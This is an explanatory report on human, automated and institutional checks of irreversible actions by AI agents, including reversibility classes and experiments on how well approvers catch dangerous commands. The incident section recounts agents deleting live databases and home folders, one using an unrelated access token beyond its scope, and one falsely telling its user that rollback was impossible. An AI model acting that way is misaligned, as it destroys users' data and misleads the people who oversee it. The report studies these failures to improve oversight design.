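# Human approval of irreversible actions by AI agents, and delayed, automated and institutional checks as alternatives

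## What does it mean for a person to approve an AI agent's action, and what other checks are there?

Human approval is the usual safeguard against serious mistakes by AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task by taking actions through tools, such as running commands, making payments or sending messages. Under live approval, the agent must stop before certain actions and wait for a person to say yes or no. This matters most for irreversible actions, whose effects nobody can undo in the time available without unreasonable effort or expense. Live approval is one kind of second check, in which someone or something other than the agent reviews the action it proposed. Other second checks happen later, or are made by a program or by an organisation, such as a bank that holds a payment overnight.

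Suppose an engineer tells an agent on Friday evening to move her company's customer records to a new database, then goes home. Over the weekend, the agent copies the records, deletes the old database, pays a supplier and emails 40,000 customers about the change. Copying leaves the original records in place, so a bad copy wastes little more than time. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the other three kinds of action as examples of irreversible actions: permanently deleting data, making payments and sending communications.

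### What the agent proposes

There is no single agreed definition of an agent. According to IMDA, agents commonly do some independent planning and decision-making, and act over several steps towards a goal set by a user. IMDA also distinguishes an agent's range of actions, which depends on its tools and its permissions on them, from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides for itself how to reach the goal. An agent that can only read the old database cannot delete it, however bad its judgement. Approval rules reduce an agent's autonomy without changing its range of actions.

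Most current agents are built around a language model, which produces only text. To act, the model writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives the values (called arguments) to run it with. Ordinary software around the model reads the tool call and carries it out. An approval rule applies after the model writes the call and before the software carries it out.

An approval request can be very terse. In the sample code of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide for developers who build agents, the person sees the agent's name, the tool, the arguments and the question "Do you approve?". For the weekend agent, the arguments might be `DROP DATABASE customers_old`. To judge this request, the person has to know that the command deletes a whole database and whether `customers_old` is the right one to delete.

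Some products, such as Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's case studies, show a plain-language explanation next to complicated commands. In CodeBuddy's example, a dense line of database code is explained as a compressed full backup that leaves the original database unmodified. This helps a good deal, but the explanation is written in the agent's voice ("I'm going to create..."), so a person who reads only the explanation is trusting the agent's account of its own command.

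### How live approval works

Approval works in much the same way across products, and OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes it in four steps. First, the software records the request for approval without running the tool. Second, the run pauses and returns the pending requests with a saved copy of its state. Third, someone approves or rejects each request. Fourth, the same run resumes from the saved state.

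How much protection this gives depends on how approval is set up. A developer can require approval for every use of a tool or only for some arguments, so that an email to 40,000 customers waits for approval but an email to one colleague does not. A person who rejects a request can attach a message for the model, and the agent may then look for another way to do the job. A person can also answer "always approve", which in OpenAI's design covers the same tool for the rest of the run. If the tool can run any database command, the engineer's "always approve" for the harmless copy on Friday also covers the deletion on Saturday.

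The pause can be long, because the software can store the paused run in a database, shut down, and resume the run when the answer arrives. If the weekend agent asks at 2 a.m. on Saturday and the engineer sees the request at 9 a.m. on Monday, the request has waited 55 hours. OpenAI advises developers who expect long waits to store a version number with the paused run, because the agent's code may change before somebody answers.

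A person can also approve a plan. In Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, a planning mode normally blocks edits to the user's source files until the user accepts a written plan. The user may then let the agent proceed without asking about each edit. This saves many interruptions but moves the user further from the command itself. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, notes that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level argument, while someone who sees every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. For example, the plan "Move the records, then retire the old database" would look sensible even if the agent later wrote the wrong database name into the delete command.

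Usually the approver is also the user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents which ask their users for permission blur the line between using a system and overseeing it. The engineer who wants the migration finished also has to consider whether it should stop.

### Gates and switches

People commonly call all of this keeping a "human in the loop". Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to aviation, where a person must prevent harm; to autonomous weapons, where a person must authorise an attack; and to machine learning, where a person supplies labels and feedback from which a model learns. The phrase now covers both an approver whose answer the system needs and a manager who could in theory overrule the system.

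In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace the image of a loop with a causal test of whether the decision would take effect without the person. A human in the loop, whom they call a gate, is someone whose contribution the process needs to produce any effective decision. A human on the loop, whom they call a switch, stands outside a process that produces decisions by default, and can prevent, change or override them.

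If nobody answers, a gate blocks the action, while a switch lets it go ahead. With a gate, for example, an old database due to be deleted over the weekend is still there on Monday, and the migration is late. A veto window is a switch, because the action takes effect after a set period unless someone has stopped it. Baum and Laux note that older scales of automation, which rank systems by how much authority the machine has, treat the move from "the computer acts if the human approves" to "the human has limited time to veto" as just another step on the scale. In their view, the move changes the kind of role the person has. IMDA's framework has four levels of involvement and doesn't mark where the same change occurs. At the third level, the agent still needs approval for critical steps such as deleting a database, and at the fourth, a human only observes.

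Whether someone is a gate or a switch depends on the decision. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that needs confirmation before it changes lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes. The engineer could likewise be a gate for the deletion and a switch for the copying, so readers learn little about a company's safeguards from the claim that it "has a human in the loop".

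For people on the loop, Baum and Laux distinguish three timings. *Synchronous* involvement means that a person watches the system work and can step in at once. It is the only one of the three that can change the decision at hand. *Asynchronous* involvement means that a person reviews what the system did, in daily logs or weekly audits, and changes how it will behave in future. *Anticipatory* involvement means that a person sets limits in advance on what the system may do and revises them with experience, for example by adjusting the thresholds at which the car brakes.

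Baum and Laux call review "asynchronous" only when it comes too late for the decision under review. They use "synchronous with latency" for cases where a person reviews a batch of decisions before any of them takes effect, however many hours the review takes. In ordinary usage, an asynchronous check is one done when it suits the reviewer rather than when the agent asks. In that wider sense, the approval that waits 55 hours for the engineer is asynchronous, even though the agent can do nothing without her. The wider sense is the natural one for asking who has to be awake on Saturday night, but a check that is asynchronous in this sense may or may not come in time.

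Baum and Laux also hold that only people on the loop exercise oversight in the proper sense. In their view, someone who must click "approve" for every decision is a working part of the process, and if she clicks out of habit she oversees nothing. They are proposing a definition and offer no experiment to support it, but it does identify a real weakness of gates, which block a bad deletion when the approver is absent but can let it through when she is inattentive.

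### Who checks, and when

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out longer and more complex sequences of actions. It lists approval checkpoints alongside monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight. Such lists mix two independent properties, who does the checking and when the check happens relative to the action. The table sorts checks on the weekend migration by both.

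| Who checks | Before the act | Between decision and effect | After the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | The engineer approves or rejects the delete command | The engineer can cancel the queued emails until Sunday noon | The engineer reads the log on Monday |
| A program | A second AI model blocks the delete command | A script compares the two databases during a one-day hold and cancels the deletion if they differ | A monitoring model flags the session once it has ended |
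| An organisation | The finance department must countersign the payment | The bank holds the payment overnight and queries it | An auditor samples the quarter's payments by agents |

An organisation acts through people and programs, but it gets its own row because its checks attach to a role or a rule and stay in place when any one person is absent, and because the checker may have no stake in the agent's task. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing oversight, divides oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance layers. As Baum and Laux explain these terms, real-time oversight covers single decisions, systemic oversight covers patterns across many decisions, and compliance oversight covers whether the arrangement as a whole meets the law and the organisation's own rules. In the framework, monitoring at each layer may be continuous, scheduled or triggered by an event.

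The middle column applies only where something delays the action's effect. An ordinary delete command takes effect immediately, so a company that wants a delay must build a hold, a set period between the decision to act and when the action takes effect. Advance limits, such as a spending cap the company sets on Friday, belong in the left column, though they restrict all of the agent's actions without anyone reviewing a particular one.

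Developers already check coding agents at several stages of the work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents and found four kinds of oversight work: setting controls beforehand, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring it as it runs, and reviewing the results. Twelve of the 17 worked at one large technology company, so the interviews are better evidence that these practices exist than of how common they are.

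The table also distinguishes "automated" from "asynchronous", two words that are often used together. An automated reviewer is a program, usually a language model, that allows or blocks an agent's action, and it can do so at the moment of the request. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews many of the agent's actions before they run, in place of the user, and the software denies an action if the reviewing server returns no verdict. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the mode as the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans from August 14, 2026, but still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar option, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the agent's limits and approval policy stay the same and only the reviewer changes.

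An automated check can also come late. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI uses a language model to monitor the coding agents that its own staff use. The model examines each session within 30 minutes of its end and passes suspicious cases to people. Because it waits for the session to end, the review can come long after a harmful action. If the weekend agent deletes the database at 2 a.m. on Saturday and finishes its work at 8 p.m. on Sunday, a review at 8:30 p.m. comes more than 42 hours after the deletion.

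People can be slower still. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing the logs of an AI learning assistant used by 159 students, and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. No tutor could stop a bad answer before a student read it. That is tolerable for a statistics exercise, since a tutor can explain the point again in class.

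A check made after an irreversible action has taken effect can limit the damage and make a repetition less likely, but it cannot prevent the act. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent takes such an action first and asks afterwards. A later check also helps prevent a repetition only if someone acts on what the reviewer finds. In the study by Faas and colleagues, the lecturer wanted to establish the quality of the tutors' feedback before using it, and updated the assistant with it only once. The tutors remained unsure whether their work mattered.

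On Monday morning the engineer can restore the old database if somebody kept a backup, ask the supplier for a refund, and take away the agent's permission to delete anything. If the email gave customers wrong instructions, she can send a correction, but many will have followed the instructions before they get it.

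## When is an action irreversible?

Until late April 2026, customers of the cloud hosting company Railway had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a storage volume, the virtual disk that holds a database, if they deleted it in the web dashboard, but none if they used the API, the interface for programs. In *Postgres volume lost*, a thread on Railway's forum, antjanlaban (2026) reported on April 13 having deleted the wrong volume through the API. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. By the end of the month, Railway had recovered another customer's database, which an AI agent had deleted with the same API call, according to the company's account of the case, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

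The same deletion could therefore be undone for two days, not at all, or in a way that Railway's own staff had ruled out. A list of dangerous commands cannot identify which actions are irreversible, because whether anyone can undo an action in time and at an acceptable cost depends on which copies exist, who can restore them, how long restoring takes, and who has seen or relied on the result in the meantime.

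*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is responsible for the action must already have the authority to restore it without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of every change can meet the first condition even if nobody has the authority to use it.

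Many actions fail these conditions but do little lasting damage, because a further step can make up for them. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, call such actions compensable and give the example of booking a ticket that the traveller can cancel for a fee. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and give each action the highest class that applies to any of its effects. The examples below come from the weekend migration.

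| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading the old database | Act |
| R1, restorable | A saved earlier state that the agent can put back, with no outsider involved | Editing a private settings file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further step at a known, limited cost | Reserving a server that the company can cancel for a fixed fee | Ask, or use a budget that people approved in advance |
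| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing a colleague's access | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No step is enough | Deleting the only copy of the records | Never act alone |

Even closing a browser tab can belong in different places in this table, depending on the browser and the type of text field. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened closed tabs, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored unsaved text in a rich-text editor (one that supports formatting).

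### Hard cases

A backup makes a deletion reversible only if the backup survives the deletion, is recent enough to be useful, and can be restored. In July 2026 a Railway customer re-attached a deleted volume during the grace period and still could not read its files, according to the forum thread *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026).

Undoing an agent's mistake can also destroy work that other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi simulated an agent's edit to a text file followed by someone else's edit to the same file. Restoring the saved copy erased the later edit in all eight trials. A program that merged the versions kept the later edit when it was in a separate paragraph, and stopped without undoing anything when both edits touched the same line. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row that someone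 had since added to it. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a check that compared the two states would have reported a perfect recovery.

Whether a payment can be reversed depends on how much time has passed. Suppose the engineer's bank lets her recall a transfer to the supplier until 6 p.m. After that, she needs the supplier to agree to a refund, which an honest supplier will probably do and a fraudster won't. Zhai and colleagues list a settled financial transaction as irreversible, and the word "settled" matters because a payment may still be recallable before then. If the agent made the payment on Friday afternoon, it was reversible at the time, but the engineer can no longer recall it when a reviewer looks at it on Monday.

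The two classifications differ on email. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if someone can delete the stored message. Each classification fits some emails better than others. A correction fixes a wrong opening time for everyone who reads it before setting out, but it can't undo an email that disclosed the staff's salaries, because the readers already know them.

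Leaking a secret can also be irreversible, and backups don't help. If the agent publishes a password, the company can replace it to shut out anyone who hasn't used it yet, but can't take back what an intruder has already copied. Replacement isn't possible if the agent publishes customers' medical histories, because the company can't change them.

A series of reversible actions can also have an irreversible result. Suppose the weekend agent deletes an old backup to free space. This is reversible, because anyone can make a new backup while the database exists. The agent then deletes the database, because its instructions list databases with backups as safe to remove. No copy of the data is left, although either deletion alone would have left one. A check that judges each command by a fixed label will allow both deletions.

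An agent can also leak data through steps that seem to change nothing. It can read a file and then open a web page whose address contains what it read, which sends the data to whoever runs the site. Waghmare and Sufi built a guard that tracks whether the agent has read any data and, once it has, treats any action that could send data out as R4. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 runs they could link a successful attack to a particular action. The guard would have requested approval for that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that covered only actions that write something. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have made 1,904 requests, nine more than the simpler rule. All of the improvement came from treating web pages as a possible way to send data out. Nobody tested whether a person would have refused the requests.

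### Why irreversibility calls for extra caution

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974) gave a reason to treat irreversible actions differently from reversible ones even when the expected costs and benefits look the same. They studied decisions such as whether to develop a stretch of wild land. If people may later learn how much the land is worth undeveloped, preserving it lets them use that information to decide whether to develop it. Economists call the benefit of keeping that choice open quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying a decision to commit to an irreversible action.

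For example, a company can save $10 in storage by deleting an old archive now. With probability 0.1, the company will learn next month that the archive is worth $80, perhaps because a court asks for it. Otherwise the archive is worth nothing. Keeping it for ever is worth 0.1 × $80 = $8 on average, so deleting it to save $10 looks right.

But the company could also wait a month and then choose. The extra month of storage costs $1, so deleting then saves $9. With probability 0.9 the archive turns out to be worthless and the company deletes it, and with probability 0.1 the company keeps something worth $80:

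0.9 × $9 + 0.1 × $80 = $16.10

Waiting is worth $6.10 more than deleting now. The comparison of $10 with $8 was wrong because it left out the option to decide later.

The case for waiting depends on the deletion being final. If the company could restore a deleted archive for free, it should delete the archive now and restore it in the one case in ten where it matters. That would be worth $17.10, which is $1 more than waiting, because the company also saves the month's storage.

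The value of waiting also depends on the chance of learning something. If no news can arrive during the month, the company's best option after waiting is to delete the archive for a gain of $9, which is $1 less than it would gain by deleting it now. The news is therefore worth $16.10 − $9 = $7.10, or $6.10 after subtracting the $1 cost of the delay. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates these two amounts, which the literature often confuses. Quasi-option value is the value of learning once one has preserved the choice ($7.10 here), while the option value used in investment theory is the net value of preserving it ($6.10).

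In general, let *p* be the probability that the archive proves valuable, *V* its value in that case, *S* the saving from deleting now and *c* the cost of waiting. Waiting is better when

*p*(*V* − *S*) > (1 − *p*)*c*

Here the left side is $7, so waiting is better than deleting as long as the delay costs less than about $7.78. Even if the company had only a one-in-seven chance of learning the archive's value in time, waiting would be worth $10.01, slightly more than deleting.

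Delay is not always the cautious choice. If the weekend agent holds back a payment and the supplier cancels the contract, the result of the delay is hard to undo. The formula also assumes that the company knows *p* and *V*. An agent that underestimates the value of a database will also underestimate the benefit of waiting before deleting it.

### Attempts to compute reversibility

In classical planning theory, according to *POLAR* (2026), an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state before it. This is a yes-or-no test, so an action counts as reversible however long that sequence is.

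Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error with rewards, turned the question into one of degree. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured how easily an agent can get from state *x* to state *y*:

*R*(*x*; *y*) = the largest achievable average of γ^*N*

*N* is the number of steps the agent takes to reach *y*, and γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.9, a state three steps away scores 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, and a state that the agent can never reach scores 0. The agent then pays a penalty for making states harder to reach than they would be from a baseline, usually what would have happened if it had done nothing. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review, gives the penalty as the average, over all possible states *s*, of

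max(0, *R*(baseline; *s*) − *R*(current; *s*))

This method penalizes an agent for each state it can no longer reach. Moving a vase brings a small penalty because the agent can move it back, while breaking the vase brings a penalty for every state in which the vase is whole. The penalty is difficult to calculate because it requires a list of all possible states. A programmer can write that list for a toy world of a few rooms, but hardly for a company's servers, its bank and the memories of its customers.

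Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) did not need the list because their method learns from the order of events. As *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes it, the method trains a classifier to predict whether a change from one state to another is more likely than the reverse. Glasses of water turn into puddles far more often than the reverse, so the classifier learns to treat spilling as irreversible. *When to Ask for Help* used a reversibility classifier to decide when a learning agent needed a person to intervene.

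*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method of learning from order because it looks only at events within a fixed window of time, so it can misjudge changes that take longer to reverse, and because it applies a single threshold of caution everywhere. A further problem for agents that work on live systems is that the classifier needs many examples of what happens after each kind of action, and collecting them there would mean taking destructive actions such as deleting databases.

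### Do language models recognise irreversible actions?

Language models start with an advantage over those agents because their training text includes many accounts of lost files and unrecoverable payments. When researchers ask them directly, they sort actions fairly well. In *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), a language model labelled software tools as destructive or not, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 51 of the 56 tools the annotators were sure about. In each disagreement, the model made the safer mistake of labelling a tool destructive when the annotators judged it reversible or harmless.

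Finer distinctions are harder to make. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools with AI help, and Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were higher. This is weak evidence about which labels are right, but the differences came partly from assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have seen a change. Any overall count, including Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agent actions are irreversible, also depends on such assumptions.

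Labelling an action when asked is easier than noticing the danger during a task. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, where one task was fine to carry out and the other contained a reason to stop, such as conflicting instructions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

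The models in *AgentAbstain* were no more careful when a mistake would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of cases where the task was to act on a system and in 61.8% of cases where it was only to report. Many changes to a system are reversible, so this comparison measures caution about consequences in general, not specifically about irreversible ones. The models are also older than the best ones available at the end of 2026.

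A closer comparison suggests that agents do give some weight to whether an action can be undone. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) repeated some of its tests on 13 agents after replacing the requested action with a reversible one, and the agents went ahead more often.

Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, tested newer models on an unusual kind of irreversibility. In 60 short stories, an agent could read records and then travel back in time to change events, but it could not change anything it had read about. For example, once the agent looked at a photograph of a dragon head left behind in a hall, it could no longer go back and load the head onto the van. In the stories where the best plan was to leave one record unread, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read it in 56% of attempts, GPT-6 Luna in 39% and DeepSeek Flash in 4%.

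Sonnet and Luna understood the rule. After reading the wrong record, they almost always gave up the blocked change or said that it would fail. Adding the note "reading this record can make some changes impossible" under every record cut the error to 1% for Sonnet and 6% for Luna. Because harmless records had the note too, it didn't indicate which ones to avoid. Time travel is very different from database administration, and models may do better with dangers they have read about. Still, the result suggests that some models can work out what an action will make impossible, but don't do so unless prompted at that moment.

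According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a request as simple as "clean the folder" can involve commands that destroy data, and the company's coding models were more likely to attempt such commands when they came across edits made by the user. To discourage this, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone.

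Agents do not reliably repair their mistakes either. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) found that even the strongest agents it tested on ordinary computer programs, including ones based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had limited ability to return to an earlier state. Telling them explicitly what to recover helped, but recovery was still incomplete. A change that an expert could easily reverse may therefore be irreversible for an agent working without human help.

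### Three accidents

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, a software development platform, when the agent deleted his live database of business contacts. In posts that LatestLY (2025) reproduces, Lemkin wrote that Replit had assured him a rollback was impossible in this case and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. He then added, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

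Accounts agree that the data was restored but differ on who restored it. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, while an article reposted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Even after the recovery, California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* repeated the agent's false statement that Lemkin could not roll back the changes. Had Lemkin believed the agent, he might have started again from nothing while a usable copy existed. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and improve its rollback systems.

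The database that Railway recovered in April 2026 belonged to PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, published an account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, before the recovery. On April 24, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a problem with its login credentials during routine work in a test environment. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, searched for a way to do so, and found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions. The agent deleted the live database in nine seconds.

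Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they appeared to have been deleted with it, and the most recent backup Crane could find was three months old. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

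Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Crane announced on Monday that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that its API now gives deletions the same 48 hours as the dashboard. The deletion was therefore technically reversible all along, but a rental desk that needed the data on Saturday morning could not get it back in time. By Monday customers were also working from the three-month-old copy, so simply replacing it with the recovered database would have erased whatever they had entered since.

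When Crane also asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. It called deleting a database volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". A model's explanation of its actions, written afterwards at a user's request, is weak evidence of why it acted, but this one shows that the model could describe the danger when asked.

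OpenAI investigated what it called a handful of reports that its model GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in July 2026. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on the coding agent Codex, explained the cause in a statement that appears in Willison (2026). The model would try to make `$HOME`, the name for the folder that holds nearly all of a user's files, refer to a temporary folder instead, and then delete the real one by mistake. Most cases occurred when users had given Codex full access without automatic review or a sandbox, which limits the files an agent can touch. One user, the investor Matt Shumer, said that he had lost almost all the files on his Mac, according to *Directory Change Triggered Failure*.

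A command to delete `$HOME` is harmless if the variable points to a temporary folder and disastrous if it doesn't. As with `customers_old`, the approver cannot tell which from the command alone. In this case, the variable's value had changed during the session.

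## Do people catch dangerous actions when they are asked to approve them?

People mostly don't catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them, according to an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 to explain why it was making auto mode the default in Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and planted one clearly dangerous command among each tester's approval requests. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it.

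The testers had signed up for a coding study and worked in an environment built for it. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their answers to permission prompts. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with the dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's automated reviewer, which blocked 937 of them (89%). It published the totals and the number of disagreements in each direction, and the remaining figures come from subtraction.

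| | Program blocked | Program allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the people and the program would have blocked 943 commands, six more than the program alone. The people blocked 15% of the commands that the program blocked, but only 5% of those it wrongly allowed, so approvers like these would have caught few of its mistakes.

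People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the program's rate stayed flat. Tiredness or habit could explain the fall, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it planted the command at a random point in each session. If careless testers got through more prompts, the late group would also contain more of them.

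The company has an interest in this result because it sells Claude Code, and an agent that needs fewer approvals can work for longer. The testers had nothing at stake, so an engineer protecting her own customers' records might read more carefully than they did. The published results don't include how many harmless commands the program would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make an agent safe, but pointed out that the program would have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands.

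### Tests in which people did better

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 34 people from outside the software industry to allow or deny each of 18 actions in an AI assistant's simulated day. The requests were in plain language. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants blocked those 59.6% of the time.

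The 34 participants were more careful about some actions than others. Twenty-seven stopped the assistant from announcing publicly that the user was travelling, while only four stopped it from phoning the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested but fairly harmless call. Twenty-two stopped it from permanently deleting an old timesheet, but about a third of the participants approved the deletion, even though it had nothing to do with the task.

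Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested a harder case, in which the request itself shows nothing wrong. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable. Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Those who saw an ordinary prompt with a short description blocked 45% of the requests that broke the instructions.

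Both results are much better than 13.6%, but the conditions were much easier. Bad requests made up 39% of requests in one experiment and 50% in the other, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw only one bad request. Sessions lasted about 11 minutes and 20 minutes. Participants had nothing to do except review, while Anthropic's testers were in the middle of coding. An engineer who uses a coding agent all day is closer to Anthropic's testers in all these respects, although she has more to lose.

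### What approval rates show

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them. That may well be true, but the approval rate is weak evidence for it.

Suppose that one request in a thousand is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, only a tenth of a percentage point less than someone who approves everything without looking. Real users reject about 30 requests in a thousand, so most of their rejections must have some other reason, such as wanting the agent to try a different approach. The approval rate doesn't show whether the one dangerous request was among those 30.

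Hospitals have the same difficulty interpreting how often doctors dismiss computer warnings. At one large teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 warnings about very severe drug interactions, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. But pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. Many of the warnings were false alarms, partly because the software did not account for relevant facts about the patient.

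Users' settings are better evidence that they are tired of prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of failures and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever that script contains. Because the sample consists of failures, it can't show how often approval works.

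Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This could be because a plan is in ordinary language, and a user who has asked for one presumably intends to read it. It could also be because a plan arrives before the agent has started, so rejecting it doesn't interrupt work in progress, as rejecting a command does. Many users seem to prefer reviewing plans to approving individual actions. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, in which 11 wanted the agent to check in at key milestones and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened.

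But people often reject a plan just to get a different one, and nobody has published how many rejected plans were dangerous. Reviewing a plan closely can also make people less attentive while the agent carries it out. Mitchell and colleagues note that the experienced developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do.

### Why reviewers miss dangerous requests

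Rarity makes dangerous requests harder to catch, even for a careful person. Suppose again that one request in a thousand is dangerous, and that 80% of dangerous requests look suspicious, as do 5% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 requests, 80 dangerous ones and 4,995 harmless ones will look suspicious. The chance that a suspicious request is dangerous is therefore

80 / (80 + 4,995) ≈ 1.6%

If half of all requests were dangerous, 94% of the suspicious-looking ones would be dangerous. At the much lower rate in this example, only 1.6% are, so a reviewer who learns from experience will come to approve suspicious requests and will be right more than 98% of the time. This habit is sensible when mistakes do little harm, but not when one of them could delete a company's records.

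Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 normal ones to the everyday work of 14 radiologists at a hospital. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the radiologists' cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in everyday work, so at least those seven were visible.

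One reading took place in the clinic and the other in a laboratory, so rarity was not the only difference between them. However, the radiologists missed more when they believed a patient's health depended on them. This weakens the objection that Anthropic's testers did badly only because they had nothing at stake. It also suggests that people would catch fewer bad requests in ordinary use than in the experiments where 39% or 50% of requests were bad.

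Attention can also fade during a long session, which psychologists call loss of vigilance. Experiments on vigilance, such as those by Baddeley and Colquhoun, suggest that people often miss rare signals. But, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, the signals in those experiments were brief. An approval request stays on the screen until someone answers it, so a person who looks away for a moment can still read it. The best direct evidence about approvals is the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) also describes a study of only four software engineers, who became less engaged as a task progressed and overlooked details of what their assistant had produced.

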